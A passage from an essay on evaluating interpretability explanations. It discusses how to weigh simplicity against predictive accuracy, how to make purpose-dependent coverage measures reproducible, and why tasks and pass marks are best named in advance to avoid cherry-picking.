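where $k(E)$ is its complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the total description length with its sign reversed. But the framework has no formula for combining everything on the list. It singles out simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important qualities for choosing between explanations, without giving them weights.

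The framework values qualities such as simplicity and accurate prediction of new data because they are signs that an explanation is true, whatever its purpose. That is a reasonable view of what makes an explanation credible. But someone choosing between a simpler explanation and one that predicts new data better will probably need to consider what the explanation is for.

### Is a measure that depends on purpose subjective?

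A coverage measure can depend on the explanation's purpose without being a matter of opinion. Similarly, a car's fuel economy depends on the route, but two testers who drive the same car on the same route in the same way should get nearly the same figure. Once researchers have stated the inputs, the weight given to each kind of error, the baseline and the limit on the explanation's size, other people can repeat the calculation. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts, a figure that depends on their own judgement as well as their purpose.

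People still have to choose the goal, and a vague goal makes success easy to claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that undisciplined pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness, where researchers succeed on easy tasks and avoid harder questions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge interpretability by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field, and they ask that the findings be both concrete and validated.

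When researchers choose the task also matters. Google DeepMind's team lets researchers explore freely and then choose a task to check what they found. This is a sensible way to test whether a finding is real, but it would be a bad way to measure coverage, because researchers would naturally choose a task that suits their explanation. To avoid this, they could name the task and the pass mark before they start, and report every task they tried.
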